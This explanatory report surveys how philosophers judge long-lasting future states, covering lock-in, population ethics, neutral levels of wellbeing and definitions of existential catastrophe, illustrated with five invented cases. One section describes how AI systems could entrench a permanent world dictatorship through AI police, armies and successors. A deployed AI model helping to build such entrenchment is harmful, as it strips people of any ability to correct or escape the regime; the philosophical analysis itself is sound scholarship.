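# How to Judge Whether a Long-Lasting Future State of the World Is Good or Bad

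## What a persistent state is, and five cases to judge

A persistent state is a condition of the world that, once entered, is likely to last a very long time. Human extinction is the standard example. Others would be a world dictatorship that never falls and a flourishing civilisation stable enough to last millions of years. Older papers call these "attractor states". Philosophers are interested in them because most of the good or bad in the future may depend on which one the world ends up in. Judging whether a persistent state is good or bad draws on moral philosophy, population ethics (how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people), decision theory and research into existential risk (the risk of losing most of humanity's potential).

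In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) compare a persistent state to a hole on a windy putting green. The wind rolls a golf ball back and forth across the turf, so its current position is little help in predicting where it will be in a minute. If the ball drops into a hole, it stays there. Extinction is one such hole, they argue, because humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. Human survival is another, though it is shallower because there is a real risk of extinction.

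### Why lasting states outweigh passing events

The argument has two premises. One is that the future could be very large. Estimating how large requires expected value, which is the average of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300 has an expected value of £3. Greaves and colleagues apply the same calculation to the number of future people. Suppose there is only a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now, and that ten billion people would live in each century until then. The expected number of future people is then at least 100 trillion, more than 10,000 times the number alive today.

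The other premise is the moral claim that when something happens makes no difference to how much it matters. If you could save one person from torture ten years from now or two people a hundred years from now, and the choice had no other effects, you should save the two. Economists discount future money because people expect to be richer later and an extra pound will then be worth less to them, but this reason does not apply to pain.

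Together, these premises imply that a small difference matters more than a large temporary one if it lasts long enough. If a war halves the world's wellbeing for ten years, a form of government that lowers wellbeing by 1% does as much damage over 500 years, and 2,000 times as much over a million years.

One objection is that the effects of an action get harder to predict the further ahead one looks, so the expected difference between any two actions may fade to nothing within a few decades. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) call this the washing-out hypothesis in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They accept that it is true of some decisions, but argue that it fails when four conditions hold together: there are at least two persistent states that differ a lot in value, the world is not yet in any of them, it might settle into one of them in the foreseeable future, and people can do something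 now to change the probabilities. An action that makes a better state more likely then has effects that last as long as that state does.

They formally define a persistent state as a set of fine-grained states that the world could be in at a single instant, such that if the world is now in one of these states, the expected time it stays within the set is extremely long.

Because a persistent state is a set, much can change within it. "Humanity exists" is a persistent state that includes the Bronze Age, the present and an empire spanning a thousand stars. One persistent state can also contain another, as "humanity exists" contains a permanent dictatorship. Judging a state therefore requires describing it in enough detail to determine its value. "Humanity exists" is too broad to judge because its value depends on how humanity lives.

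Because the definition uses expected duration, a state can count as persistent even if it will very probably end soon. For example, a regime with a 99% chance of falling within a decade and a 1% chance of lasting a billion years has an expected duration of about ten million years. For ordinary purposes, it is safer to require both a long expected duration and a good chance of actually lasting.

### Persistent, irreversible and locked in

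People often use these three words as if they were interchangeable, and they are not.

A state is persistent if the world is likely to stay in it for a long time, and irreversible if no way back exists. A state can therefore last very long without being irreversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats civilisational collapse as a large and persistent decline in the capacities that keep global civilisation running, and allows that a long collapse can also be recoverable. For example, survivors might farm for ten thousand years and then build cities again.

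In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill says the best definition of lock-in he knows comes from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). A feature of the world becomes locked in at some time if, before that time, there was notable uncertainty about how the feature would turn out in the long run, and after it far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability. These probabilities are roughly those an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours run their course.

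Extinction is a lock-in event on this definition. Finnveden and colleagues also give a less familiar example, in which many independent groups send settlers into space in different directions, and nobody can ever coordinate the whole of humanity again. They worry most about global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller range than was possible before and are very unlikely ever to adopt values from outside it.

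A lock-in event doesn't require a feature of the world to appear and then stay fixed. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after someone builds a superintelligent AI that does what its makers want. In either case, the system of government might change many times afterwards, but this would still be a lock-in event because the outcome could shape the whole of the later future. Conversely, if humanity had been certain to go extinct all along, the world would enter a persistent state without any lock-in, since there would have been no uncertainty to remove.

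The definition has two drawbacks, which its defenders admit. First, it draws no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary historical influence, because "notable" uncertainty is a matter of degree. Second, it covers two very different societies: one that rashly and permanently fixes its current best guess about how to live, and one that has thought for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains willing to. The second drawback is almost an advantage when judging states, because it stops anyone from treating "locked in" as another word for "bad". For example, a society might do well to lock in some basic human rights.

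Defining a locked-in state by how probable a change is avoids two problems with defining it as a state that nobody can leave. Toby Ord comes close to the second definition in *The Precipice* (2020), where lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. MacAskill objects that this misses some of the central cases. Suppose a dictator could have abolished the dictatorship on any day of the past million years, and could still do so tomorrow, but never will. One person's change of mind would end this state, but that makes no difference to the people who live and die under it. Finnveden and colleagues add that one must first decide whose abilities count. If the rulers have designed their subjects to dislike any change of regime, it is debatable whether the subjects are able to change it. We can ask how probable a change is without settling that question.

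A definition can also be too broad. *What is lock-in*, a survey of definitions by the research group Formation Research, defines lock-in as any feature of the world that stays stable, within reasonable error bounds, for a long time. The Great Wall of China and the pyramids of Giza then count as lock-ins. The survey classes such examples as "neutral" lock-in, but a definition that needs this category is less useful than one would like. Being strict about what counts as stable makes the definition too narrow, because it excludes a society that repeats the same cycle of boom and bust forever.

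MacAskill therefore puts his weight on a different notion, persistent path-dependence, which has three conditions:

1. The effect could easily have failed to occur if history had gone another way. The Sun's eventual destruction of life on Earth does not qualify, as it will happen whatever anyone does in this century.
2. It lasts, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of the time that civilisation lasts, assuming that this is long. The borders of the Roman Empire do not qualify.
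3. It changes, in a predictable direction, what one should expect the future to be worth. If the whole world settled for ever on one of two equally good calendars, that would meet the first two conditions and fail this one.

The third condition makes judging necessary, because we cannot determine from history or engineering whether a lasting difference makes the world better, worse, or neither.

### How a state could last

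Nothing in politics has lasted a million years. Finnveden and colleagues discuss what has brought regimes down: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, new technologies that favour new values, and internal rebellion. They and MacAskill describe mechanisms that could remove these causes. Most of the mechanisms assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. A dominant power could train an AGI to understand a constitution, give it control of the police and the army, keep copies in many places, and occasionally restart the original to check whether its successors had drifted. Rulers might stop dying, through medicine or as digital copies of themselves; MacAskill gives the example of a Politburo made up entirely of copies of Stalin. Rulers who chose to die could design their successors by picking the preferences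 of AI systems and perhaps of the children who come after them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also raises the possibility of commitments that bind people indefinitely. A world government would have no outside rivals to conquer it or show its citizens a better life. Even without a world government, every power might keep what it had if defending territory became much easier than attacking it. Star systems, if they are easy to defend, could belong for ever to whoever got there first.

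Finnveden and colleagues argue that such stability is feasible but say little about how likely it is. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a society could last that long by stagnating completely. For trillions of years they lean towards "possible". They think a meeting with aliens is the most likely thing to end such stability, and they concede that they have no argument that rules out every way an AI's values might drift. Holden Karnofsky relied on billion-year stability in a series of essays about the importance of this century. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he later called it one of the weakest parts of his argument and described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". Individual mechanisms may also contribute less to stability than they seem to. Finnveden and colleagues report an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that an end to ageing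 would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. The economist Bryan Caplan, on the other hand, thinks that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China.

MacAskill argues that a government would not need to assemble all this machinery at the start. If it can secure itself for ten years, use those years to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure the next forty, it may never be weak. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The argument seems right as far as it goes, but every stage has to succeed, and if each success is only probable, the whole series is less probable than any one of them. Anyone who finds this far-fetched should lower their estimate of how likely a given state is to last, but not their estimate of how good it would be if it did.

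### What a judgement consists of

Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) lists the three main accounts of what it consists in. Hedonists hold that it depends only on how good or bad a person's conscious experiences are. On objective-list views, things such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty also make a life go better. On preference-satisfaction views, wellbeing is getting what you want, in some sense of "want". For people alive today, the three accounts mostly have the same practical implications, since health, money and education tend to improve wellbeing on all of them. The implications differ once somebody can design minds, because a designer can produce bliss without knowledge, or satisfied wants without much happiness.

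The valence of a state is whether it is good, bad or neutral, measured from a stated zero point. The zero point matters because the same world can be good compared with an empty one and bad compared with what its inhabitants might have built. Valence applies to a single state, while expected value applies to the whole gamble when the world might end up in any of several states.

The judgement then goes in this order:

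1. Describe the state: who lives in it, how many of them there are, how their lives go and who holds power.
2. Choose the zero point, and whatever else to compare the state with.
3. Add up the lives, which takes a rule for comparing populations of different sizes and for setting happiness against suffering.
4. Weigh anything that counts besides happiness and suffering, and decide how much a single flaw takes away.
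5. Allow for the chance that the values behind the first four steps are mistaken.
6. Ask whether anyone could later put the state right, and what it costs if they could not.
7. Bring in probabilities, and turn the verdict into priorities among risks.

Keeping the steps separate helps show where a disagreement lies. Two people who disagree about whether a mild dictatorship is a bad outcome may agree on every fact about it and on how to add up the lives in it, and differ only on the second step.

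### The five cases

This report applies the steps to five invented states and one invented ideal. The numbers, also invented, measure wellbeing per person per year, where 0 is a year that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. Each population stays the same size from year to year. Because the numbers are yearly, they don't depend on how long a state lasts, which we consider only when setting priorities.

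| Case | Who lives in it | Wellbeing per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Empty future | Nobody | None; the state as a whole counts 0 |
| 2. Permanent dictatorship | 10 billion people | +2 |
| 3. Contented subjects | 10 billion people, engineered to approve of their rulers | +20 in felt happiness; +1 if autonomy and knowledge count |
| 4. Common-sense utopia | 100 billion people | +80 |
| 5. Vast mixed civilisation | 10 trillion beings | +10 for 99% of them; -100 for the other 1% |
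| Reference best | 10 trillion beings | +80 |

In the empty future, humanity goes extinct and no other species, or civilisation from elsewhere, ever takes its place. Whether one eventually would in reality is a serious question.

The permanent dictatorship resembles what Greaves and MacAskill call an entrenchment scenario. An authoritarian country builds superintelligent AI first and uses it to dominate the world. AI police prevent rebellion, an AI army prevents coups, and the leader hands control to an AI successor with the same goals. Ord would class it as an enforced dystopia, one that a small group wants and imposes on the rest. The score of +2 is deliberately above zero because people in this world have lives that are just worth living, and there is no torture on a planetary scale.

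In the third case, the rulers don't need the police because they designed their subjects to approve of the regime. MacAskill thinks a lasting dictatorship is much more likely to take this form than to have a population that secretly hates it. The case fits Ord's idea of a desired dystopia, which *What is lock-in* describes as a world that people want, although they are misguided and it falls far short of what they could have had. The case has two scores because accounts of wellbeing disagree about it. A hedonist would give it +20. Someone who thinks a good life also needs autonomy and knowledge would give it +1, and must then say that these contented subjects are slightly worse off than the discontented ones in case 2. A preference-satisfaction view could support either score, depending on whether it counts wants that someone else installed.

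Common-sense utopia and its population of a hundred billion come from Moorhouse and MacAskill, but the +80 does not. Everyone is wonderfully happy. People may do almost anything that does not harm others, bargaining has replaced war, the Earth's environment has recovered, and there is very little suffering among animals or digital minds. Many people would describe roughly this future if asked for one with nothing wrong with it.

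The vast mixed civilisation has ten trillion beings, a hundred times as many as common-sense utopia, and many of them may be digital. Most have modest, decent lives, but one in a hundred has a life at -100. That is a hundred billion beings, equal to the entire population of common-sense utopia. This could happen without anyone intending it. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a society might go on treating digital minds as it treats software today, as property to use as the owner likes, and some owners would use them very badly.

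The reference best is a stand-in for the best feasible future, the one humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well. It has as many beings as the vast mixed civilisation, and each lives as well as a citizen of common-sense utopia. It therefore improves on common-sense utopia only in size, and on the vast mixed civilisation only in how well its inhabitants live.

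## Choosing what to compare the state with

The permanent dictatorship is better than an empty world, far worse than common-sense utopia, and worth almost nothing compared with the reference best. These verdicts don't conflict, because each compares the dictatorship with something different.

Writers on the long-run future use five comparisons:

| Compare the state with | To find out |
|---|---|
| Extinction | whether it would be better for this state to come about than for humanity to end |
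| A neutral life | whether the people in it have good lives |
| The present world | whether it would be an improvement on today |
| The future we now expect | whether its arrival would be good or bad news |
| The best feasible future | how much of what humanity could have had is missing |

### Extinction

Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a pandemic that could kill everyone needs to know the difference in value between the future with humanity and the future without it, so extinction is the natural zero. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, measures the value of humanity's future as the value the world would lose if everyone died immediately and painlessly. This leaves out whatever would have happened anyway, such as the pleasures of aliens whom humans never meet. It also doesn't require an empty world to have zero value in itself. Similarly, sea level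 is an arbitrary zero for altitude, but measuring from it still gives the right difference in height between two mountains.

Using extinction as the zero does not settle whether extinction would be bad. Greaves notes that on some population views (rules for ranking outcomes with different numbers of lives), there may be little wrong with the absence of people who would otherwise have existed. Other views give suffering much more weight than happiness, and some writers think humans harm other animals so much that the world would be better off without us. Anyone who holds such a view can still measure from extinction, but may rate many futures in which humanity survives below zero.

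We also need to define extinction carefully. Every species ends eventually, if only when the universe runs down, so Greaves counts only a premature end as a catastrophe. The loss of *Homo sapiens* need not matter in itself either. If our descendants evolve into another species, or sentient AI systems replace us, their lives may be as valuable as ours. Even an AI that feels nothing could take over without disaster if it then created many beings with good lives. We therefore set the zero at a future like case 1, in which humanity ends and leaves no valuable successor.

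### A neutral life

To add up the lives within a world, we also need a zero for each life, the point at which it stops being bad. If two worlds contain the same number of people, the position of this zero doesn't affect the comparison, because moving it changes both totals by the same amount. If the numbers differ, moving it can change which world comes out better. The vast mixed civilisation averages +8.9 per being, so its ten trillion beings have a total of 89 trillion a year, eleven times the total for common-sense utopia. Now suppose the true zero is 9 points higher than we thought. Common-sense utopia only drops from +80 to +71 per person, but the vast mixed civilisation drops to -0.1 per being, so its total becomes negative and common-sense utopia comes out better.

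The meaning of "nothing" is not obvious here. In *Better than nothing*, Brown (2023) points out that the phrase normally has an unspoken baseline. If vinegar on your chips is better than nothing, "nothing" means plain chips. If another year of life is better than nothing, it means a life that ends a year sooner. A whole life has no such baseline, because taking it away leaves no life to compare it with.

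Brown finds a limitation in each of the usual answers. One is that "nothing" means never having existed, but he doubts that the comparison makes sense, since someone who never exists is neither well off nor badly off. Another is that a good life has more good in it than bad. This fails if pain counts for more than pleasure. If one unit of pain cancels two units of pleasure, a life with 12 units of pleasure and 8 of pain is worth -4, while a life with 1 unit of pleasure and 2 of pain is worth -3, so the life with more pleasure than pain is worse. A third answer compares every life with an empty one, such as a life spent in a coma. That handles the example, but it assumes that we can measure a life by adding up its good and bad features, and it rules out the view that an empty life is itself bad.

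A fourth approach defines the zero for a whole life in terms of neutral moments. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ethically Neutral* (Bykvist 2007) develops a version from a suggestion by the philosopher John Broome. Your life is neutral at a given moment if its continuing in the same way would be exactly as good for you as its ending. A whole life is neutral if it is as good for you as a life that is neutral at every moment, good if it is better than that, and bad if it is worse. Brown argues that definitions of this type also exclude some theories of wellbeing, so none of the four approaches is fully general. The fourth suits the five cases because they are scored by year.

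Broome distinguishes two zeros in *Weighing Lives* (2004). At the first, continuing a life is neither better nor worse for the person who lives it. At the second, which he calls the neutral level for existence, adding a new person makes the world neither better nor worse. He puts the second zero higher. Perhaps, as Cullity suggests in a review of the book, a life has to be highly satisfactory before adding it improves the world. If the second zero corresponds to +3 a year, the permanent dictatorship is worse than an empty world, even though everyone in it has reason to go on living.

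Broome separates the two zeros because a life just worth continuing at every moment may be as poor as a life in a coma, and it would plausibly be better if such a life never started. Bykvist replies that this life is neutral for the person, so it can't be bad for them, and its badness would have to come from something else. The obvious candidate is meaninglessness. But a life that scores 0 at every moment might also be full of worthwhile struggle whose pains exactly balance its pleasures, so we can't infer from the scores alone that it is meaningless. Bykvist would therefore put both zeros in the same place, as the five cases do. His reply is strong against someone who thinks only wellbeing matters, but weaker against someone who thinks meaning counts separately.

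Many people would reject any single neutral level because they feel that, over a wide range of wellbeing, adding a person is neither good nor bad. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, shares this intuition but argues that we have to give it up. In Cullity's illustration of the argument, we begin with three people at +10 and add a fourth at either +10 or +1, both within the supposed neutral range. If "neutral" means "equally good", both larger worlds are as good as the original, and so as good as each other. But they contain the same four people, and the fourth is much worse off in the second.

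One might answer that the larger worlds are neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the original. Neutrality then becomes what Broome calls greedy, because adding people can cancel out other goods and bads. Suppose one world has four people with wellbeing 10, 10, 5 and 5, and another has three people with 10, 10 and 1. The first world is plainly better. If we measure each person's wellbeing relative to the neutral level and add up the results, the first world scores 30 and the second 21 when the level is 0, but they score -10 and -9 when it is 10. Someone who treats the whole range from 0 to 10 as neutral must therefore say that neither world is better. Persistent states nearly always differ in population, so a wide neutral range would leave us unable to rank many of them.

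Surveys have not established where the zero is either. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, Happier Lives Institute, 2026) collects eight estimates of the neutral point on a 0 to 10 scale, ranging from 0.56 to 6.05 with an average of 2.82. Much of the spread comes from how the question is worded. In one pilot survey, people gave an average of 1.26 when asked at what point life is no longer worth living, and 5.30 when asked for the balance point between satisfied and dissatisfied. Most of the samples were small. The choice of neutral point affects how much saving a life is worth. If someone would live another 30 years at 7 out of 10, saving them is worth 60 points with the neutral point at 5, and 150 with it at 2. Dupret and Plant think the right answer may depend on what wellbeing is, which no survey can settle.

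We should therefore be much less sure whether a state is good or bad if it is full of mediocre lives than if it is full of wonderful or terrible ones. Our judgment of the permanent dictatorship could easily change, but common-sense utopia would turn out to be bad only if we were wrong about almost everything.

### The present world and the future we now expect

In everyday speech, a good future is one better than today. If we leave out animals, the present world, with about eight billion people, has a higher yearly total than the permanent dictatorship as long as the average person's year is worth more than +2.5. But leaving out animals is a large omission. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing, in which case the world may be no better than it was centuries ago. Once we count animals, the value of today's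 world is as hard to determine as the value of the future state we are comparing it with.

"Better than today" is also a low standard on many moral views. Moorhouse and MacAskill list things happening now that people with different outlooks would regard as catastrophes: more than 70 million abortions a year, millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases, the destruction of ecosystems, and the loss of religious faith. The standard would also rise over time, because people who reached a future that now seems nearly perfect would get used to it and then notice how much better things could be. But the main problem with this benchmark is that the present world will not last for a million years, and a persistent state replaces whatever else would have filled that time.

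We don't know what would have happened otherwise, but we can compare the state with the current expected value of the future. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of the reference best, which has a total of 800 trillion a year, and an 80% chance of extinction. The expected value is then 160 trillion a year. If common-sense utopia became permanent instead, its total of 8 trillion a year would be 95% below that. Now suppose the evidence supports only a 1% chance of common-sense utopia and a 99% chance of extinction. The expected value is then 80 billion a year, and common-sense utopia would be a hundred times better than that.

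The same state can be terrible or wonderful news, depending on what people had reason to expect. Expected value is therefore a good benchmark for decisions, since our actions change probabilities, but a poor one for describing a state. People living in common-sense utopia would be no worse off if their ancestors had reason to hope for more.

### The best feasible future and the gamble test

The fifth comparison is with the best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill set this at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, which means there is only a one in ten thousand chance of a better future. Extinction and the best feasible future then serve as the two fixed points of a scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for a thermometer.

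We can score any other state by comparing it with a gamble between the best feasible future, which scores 1, and extinction, which scores 0. A state scores p if having it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a probability p of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. For example, a state scores 0.3 if having it for certain is as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction.

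Scoring a state that is worse than extinction requires a different gamble. Suppose we must choose between certain extinction and a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability q and the bad state otherwise. If the two options are equally good, the bad state scores -q/(1 - q). This score is -1 if q is 50% and -9 if q is 90%.

The test only works for moral views that rank gambles in an orderly way. The standard conditions are the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

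- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** mixing the same third possibility into two gambles, with the same probability, does not change which is better.

A view on which some states cannot be compared fails the first condition and may give no score. But as Moorhouse and MacAskill note, the conditions allow views on which people do not always have to bring about the best outcome.

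The total view ranks outcomes by the sum of all wellbeing. If we accept this view, rank gambles by their expected totals, and assume that every state lasts equally long, each state's score is its total wellbeing divided by that of the reference best.

| Case | Total wellbeing per year | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Empty future | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Permanent dictatorship | 20 billion | 0.000025 |
| 3. Contented subjects | 200 billion in felt happiness; 10 billion if autonomy and knowledge count | 0.00025 or 0.0000125 |
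| 4. Common-sense utopia | 8 trillion | 0.01 |
| 5. Vast mixed civilisation | 89 trillion | 0.11 |
| Reference best | 800 trillion | 1 |

A state can therefore be good in itself and still lack nearly all the achievable value. In common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy, but 99% of the achievable value is missing. The permanent dictatorship is also better than extinction, but it achieves only one part in 40,000 of that value.

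If common-sense utopia scores 0.01, then a 2% chance of the reference best with a 98% chance of extinction is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia, which many people will find hard to accept. We could avoid this conclusion by being cautious about large gambles, or by holding that the value of a future has a ceiling, so that adding more happy people eventually makes little difference. In an illustration with made-up numbers, Moorhouse and MacAskill give common-sense utopia 0.0001 on a view without a ceiling and 0.8 on a view with one. Because a state's score depends on the moral view used, we should always say which view we are using.

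Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future mostly great if it scores more than 0.5, but crossing that threshold adds no extra value. The scale is defined so that moving from 0.10 to 0.20 is worth exactly as much as moving from 0.45 to 0.55.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The definitions of existential catastrophe rely on different comparisons, so an event can qualify under one and not under another.

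The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is extinction, but *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) shows why this is too narrow. In its example, a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth, nobody can escape it, and after thousands of years a supervolcano kills everyone. Most of the damage happens when the regime takes over, but under this definition only the eruption counts as the catastrophe.

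The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk, and his 2013 definition covers the takeover. On it, an existential catastrophe is either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He divides such catastrophes into four classes, using the idea of technological maturity, which is roughly the point at which a civilisation has developed nearly all the technology it could:

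1. Human extinction: humanity ends before it reaches maturity.
2. Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity.
3. Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity, but in a form that is dismally and irreparably flawed.
4. Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them.

The empty future could belong to the first class or the fourth, depending on when humanity ends. The permanent dictatorship, which has superintelligent AI, fits the third. Common-sense utopia is hard to classify because its loss of 99% of the achievable value on the total view is drastic, but hardly anyone would call it dismal.

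In *The Precipice*, Ord gives a shorter definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He doesn't mention extinction separately, because extinction destroys that potential too. Both definitions depend on what "potential" means, and Greaves considers three readings.

One could define potential as the value of the best future still possible. Her counterexample is *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch*, in which a totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but has about a 1% chance of falling. The best possible future is still as good as it was before the takeover, so by this definition the takeover has destroyed no potential, even though the concept was meant to cover events like this.

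Potential might instead mean the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can. But this reading assumes that people won't act badly, and we fear many of these catastrophes because we expect that they will. The last possibility is that potential just means expected value, in which case Greaves thinks it is clearer to say "expected value".

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already defined an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". By this definition, if a regime takes over and leaves only a slim chance of escape, that is one catastrophe, and losing that chance later is a second, because most of the remaining expected value is lost with it.

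Greaves makes this more precise. Let E be the expected value of the future on the present evidence, E_C the expected value if event C were to happen, and E_X the expected value if humanity were to go extinct immediately and painlessly. C is an existential catastrophe if

E - E_C > α(E - E_X)

where α is a large fraction, such as 0.9 or 0.5. In words, the event must cost more than a large fraction of what immediate extinction would cost. Her preferred definition adds that the loss must be permanent.

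Both sides of the inequality are differences, so adding the same amount to the value of every future doesn't affect the result, and we can apply the test without knowing where the true zero is. However, the result does depend on what we expected before the event. If the evidence supported a 20% chance of the reference best and an 80% chance of extinction, the permanent arrival of common-sense utopia would reduce expected value by 152 trillion out of 160 trillion, which is a large enough loss to count as an existential catastrophe even with α at 0.9.

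The inequality also assumes that extinction would be very bad, as Greaves acknowledges. If we expected the future to be worse than extinction, the right-hand side would be negative. An event that made no difference would cause a loss of 0, which is more than a negative number, so it would count as an existential catastrophe. People who expect such a future need another benchmark.

### Secret lock-in and short-lived suffering

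Greaves illustrates a difficulty with the phrase "if event C were to happen" using a case she calls *Secret lock-in*. A dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for most people. They organise a resistance and have good reason to expect success. But powerful AI has made the regime permanent. At first only the regime's inner circle knows this, but later everyone finds out.

The takeover seems to be the catastrophe, and the discovery only reveals it. A definition that uses expected value could get this wrong. Suppose that before the discovery, the evidence supported a 90% chance of overthrowing the regime and reaching the reference best, so the expected value was about 720 trillion. The usual way to take account of an event is conditioning, which means keeping only the possibilities in which the event happens and rescaling their probabilities. In nearly all the possibilities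 where people find convincing evidence of a lock-in, there is a lock-in. Conditioning on the discovery therefore lowers the expected value to about 20 billion, and the definition counts the discovery itself as an existential catastrophe.

Greaves instead uses counterfactual imaging, which moves the probability of each possible world to the world that would result if the event occurred. Finding evidence of a lock-in would not cause one, so the probability of a world where the regime is vulnerable moves to a world where it is still vulnerable but the evidence is misleading. The chance of overthrowing the regime stays at 90%, so the discovery does not count as a catastrophe.

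Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid the problem in another way, by using objective probabilities. The regime's objective chance of lasting was already close to 1 when the lock-in happened, whatever anyone believed. But if physics is deterministic, the actual future has always had a probability of 1, and nothing ever changes that. We would then need the sort of chance we attribute to a coin toss, or that President Kennedy had in mind when he put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis between one in three and even. Greaves thinks this could work, but prefers probabilities based on evidence because it is unclear which level of description we should use to define the chances. On her approach, though, a catastrophe no longer lowers expected value once everyone knows about it, because their probabilities already reflect it. One solution is to judge the catastrophe by the evidence available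 before it happened.

Greaves's requirement of permanence comes from a case called *Short-lived astronomical suffering*. A powerful sadist creates an enormous number of people this century, more than we expect to live after 2200, and tortures them throughout their lives. They leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. The loss of value could be as great as from extinction, but the world never enters a bad persistent state. Greaves suggests excluding the case because it is unrealistic and the catastrophes that people worry about lower the value of the whole future. Excluding it is a decision about what to study and gives us no reason to think the suffering matters less.

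Requiring permanence could bring back an old problem. If people escape from a dictatorship against the odds, their loss was not permanent, but it seems strange for their luck to change what the takeover was. We can avoid this by requiring instead that, at the time of the takeover, people should expect every later period to go worse. A lucky escape does not change what they should have expected.

### Value after the event and expected value

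Alternatively, we could define an existential catastrophe as an event that actually causes the loss of most of the value of humanity's future. On this definition, the takeover with the narrow escape hatch has about a 99% chance of being a catastrophe, but nobody will know whether it is one until the regime falls or humanity ends.

Greaves sees nothing wrong in principle with calling an event an existential catastrophe because of its actual effects, but this has odd results. Suppose you help someone across the road. The delay changes which people meet and which children are born, and a century later one of their descendants establishes a permanent dictatorship. Your good deed would then count as an existential catastrophe. This would not be a reason to stop helping people across roads, since refusing to help is just as likely to have such an effect. But it shows why a definition used for making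 decisions should rely on what we could have expected.

The two kinds of judgement differ most clearly if we give the permanent dictatorship a 1% chance of escape to the reference best. If we ignore the years before the escape, this chance contributes 0.01 × 8 × 10¹⁴, or 8 trillion a year, to the dictatorship's expected value. The other 99% adds only about 20 billion, so the total is almost exactly the value of common-sense utopia fixed forever.

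On the total view, then, someone choosing between these two futures in advance should be close to indifferent, even though the outcomes would probably be very different. Under the dictatorship, there is a 99% chance that ten billion people at a time live at +2 for as long as the state lasts, and a 1% chance that ten trillion live at +80. If the escape route closes, the dictatorship loses more than 99% of its expected value. Common-sense utopia is fixed from the start, so it faces no such risk. When someone calls one state "as good as" another, we need to know whether they mean the state itself or its prospects.

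If the escape succeeds, expected value rises a hundredfold. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. They suggest that the origin of life was one, and they call the chance of such an event existential hope. Greaves's version of eucatastrophe requires a gain at least comparable to the expected value the future already had.

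Preventing catastrophes and pursuing eucatastrophes are often the same activity. Suppose the future will be either the reference best or common-sense utopia, with equal probability, so that the expected value is 404 trillion. Securing the reference best would nearly double that value, and ending up with common-sense utopia would lose 98% of it. Anything that makes the reference best more likely also makes common-sense utopia less likely. But if the reference best is 99% likely, securing it adds only 1%, while missing it loses 99%, so a catastrophe is still possible but a eucatastrophe is not.

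## Adding up the lives: numbers, happiness and suffering

So far we have scored the five cases on the total view, which ranks the vast mixed civilisation far above common-sense utopia even though a hundred billion of its inhabitants live at -100. Many people would reverse this ranking, which requires a different rule for adding up lives.

Most of the rules have a simple formula. Let n be the number of beings in a state and x the wellbeing of each one.

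| Population view | Value of a state |
|---|---|
| Total | Sum of x |
| Average | Sum of x, divided by n |
| Variable value | Average × g(n), where g rises with n towards a ceiling |
| Critical-level | Sum of (x - c), where c is the critical level |
| Prioritarian | Sum of f(x), where f rises less steeply the better off someone already is |
| Suffering-weighted | Total happiness - w × total suffering |

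Person-affecting views are missing from the table because they compare two states person by person and don't give a single state a value of its own.

### The total view and the repugnant conclusion

The best argument for the total view is that it lets us ignore people whom a choice doesn't affect, a property called separability. If you are deciding whether to have a child, it matters how the child's life will go and how it will affect other people, but not how happy people were in ancient Egypt. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's objection to views that lack this property: "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children."

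In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), William MacAskill cites a proof by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson that, given some standard technical assumptions, only critical-level views are separable. Anyone who accepts those assumptions and wants a separable view can therefore choose only the value of the critical level, c. Setting c to 0 gives the total view.

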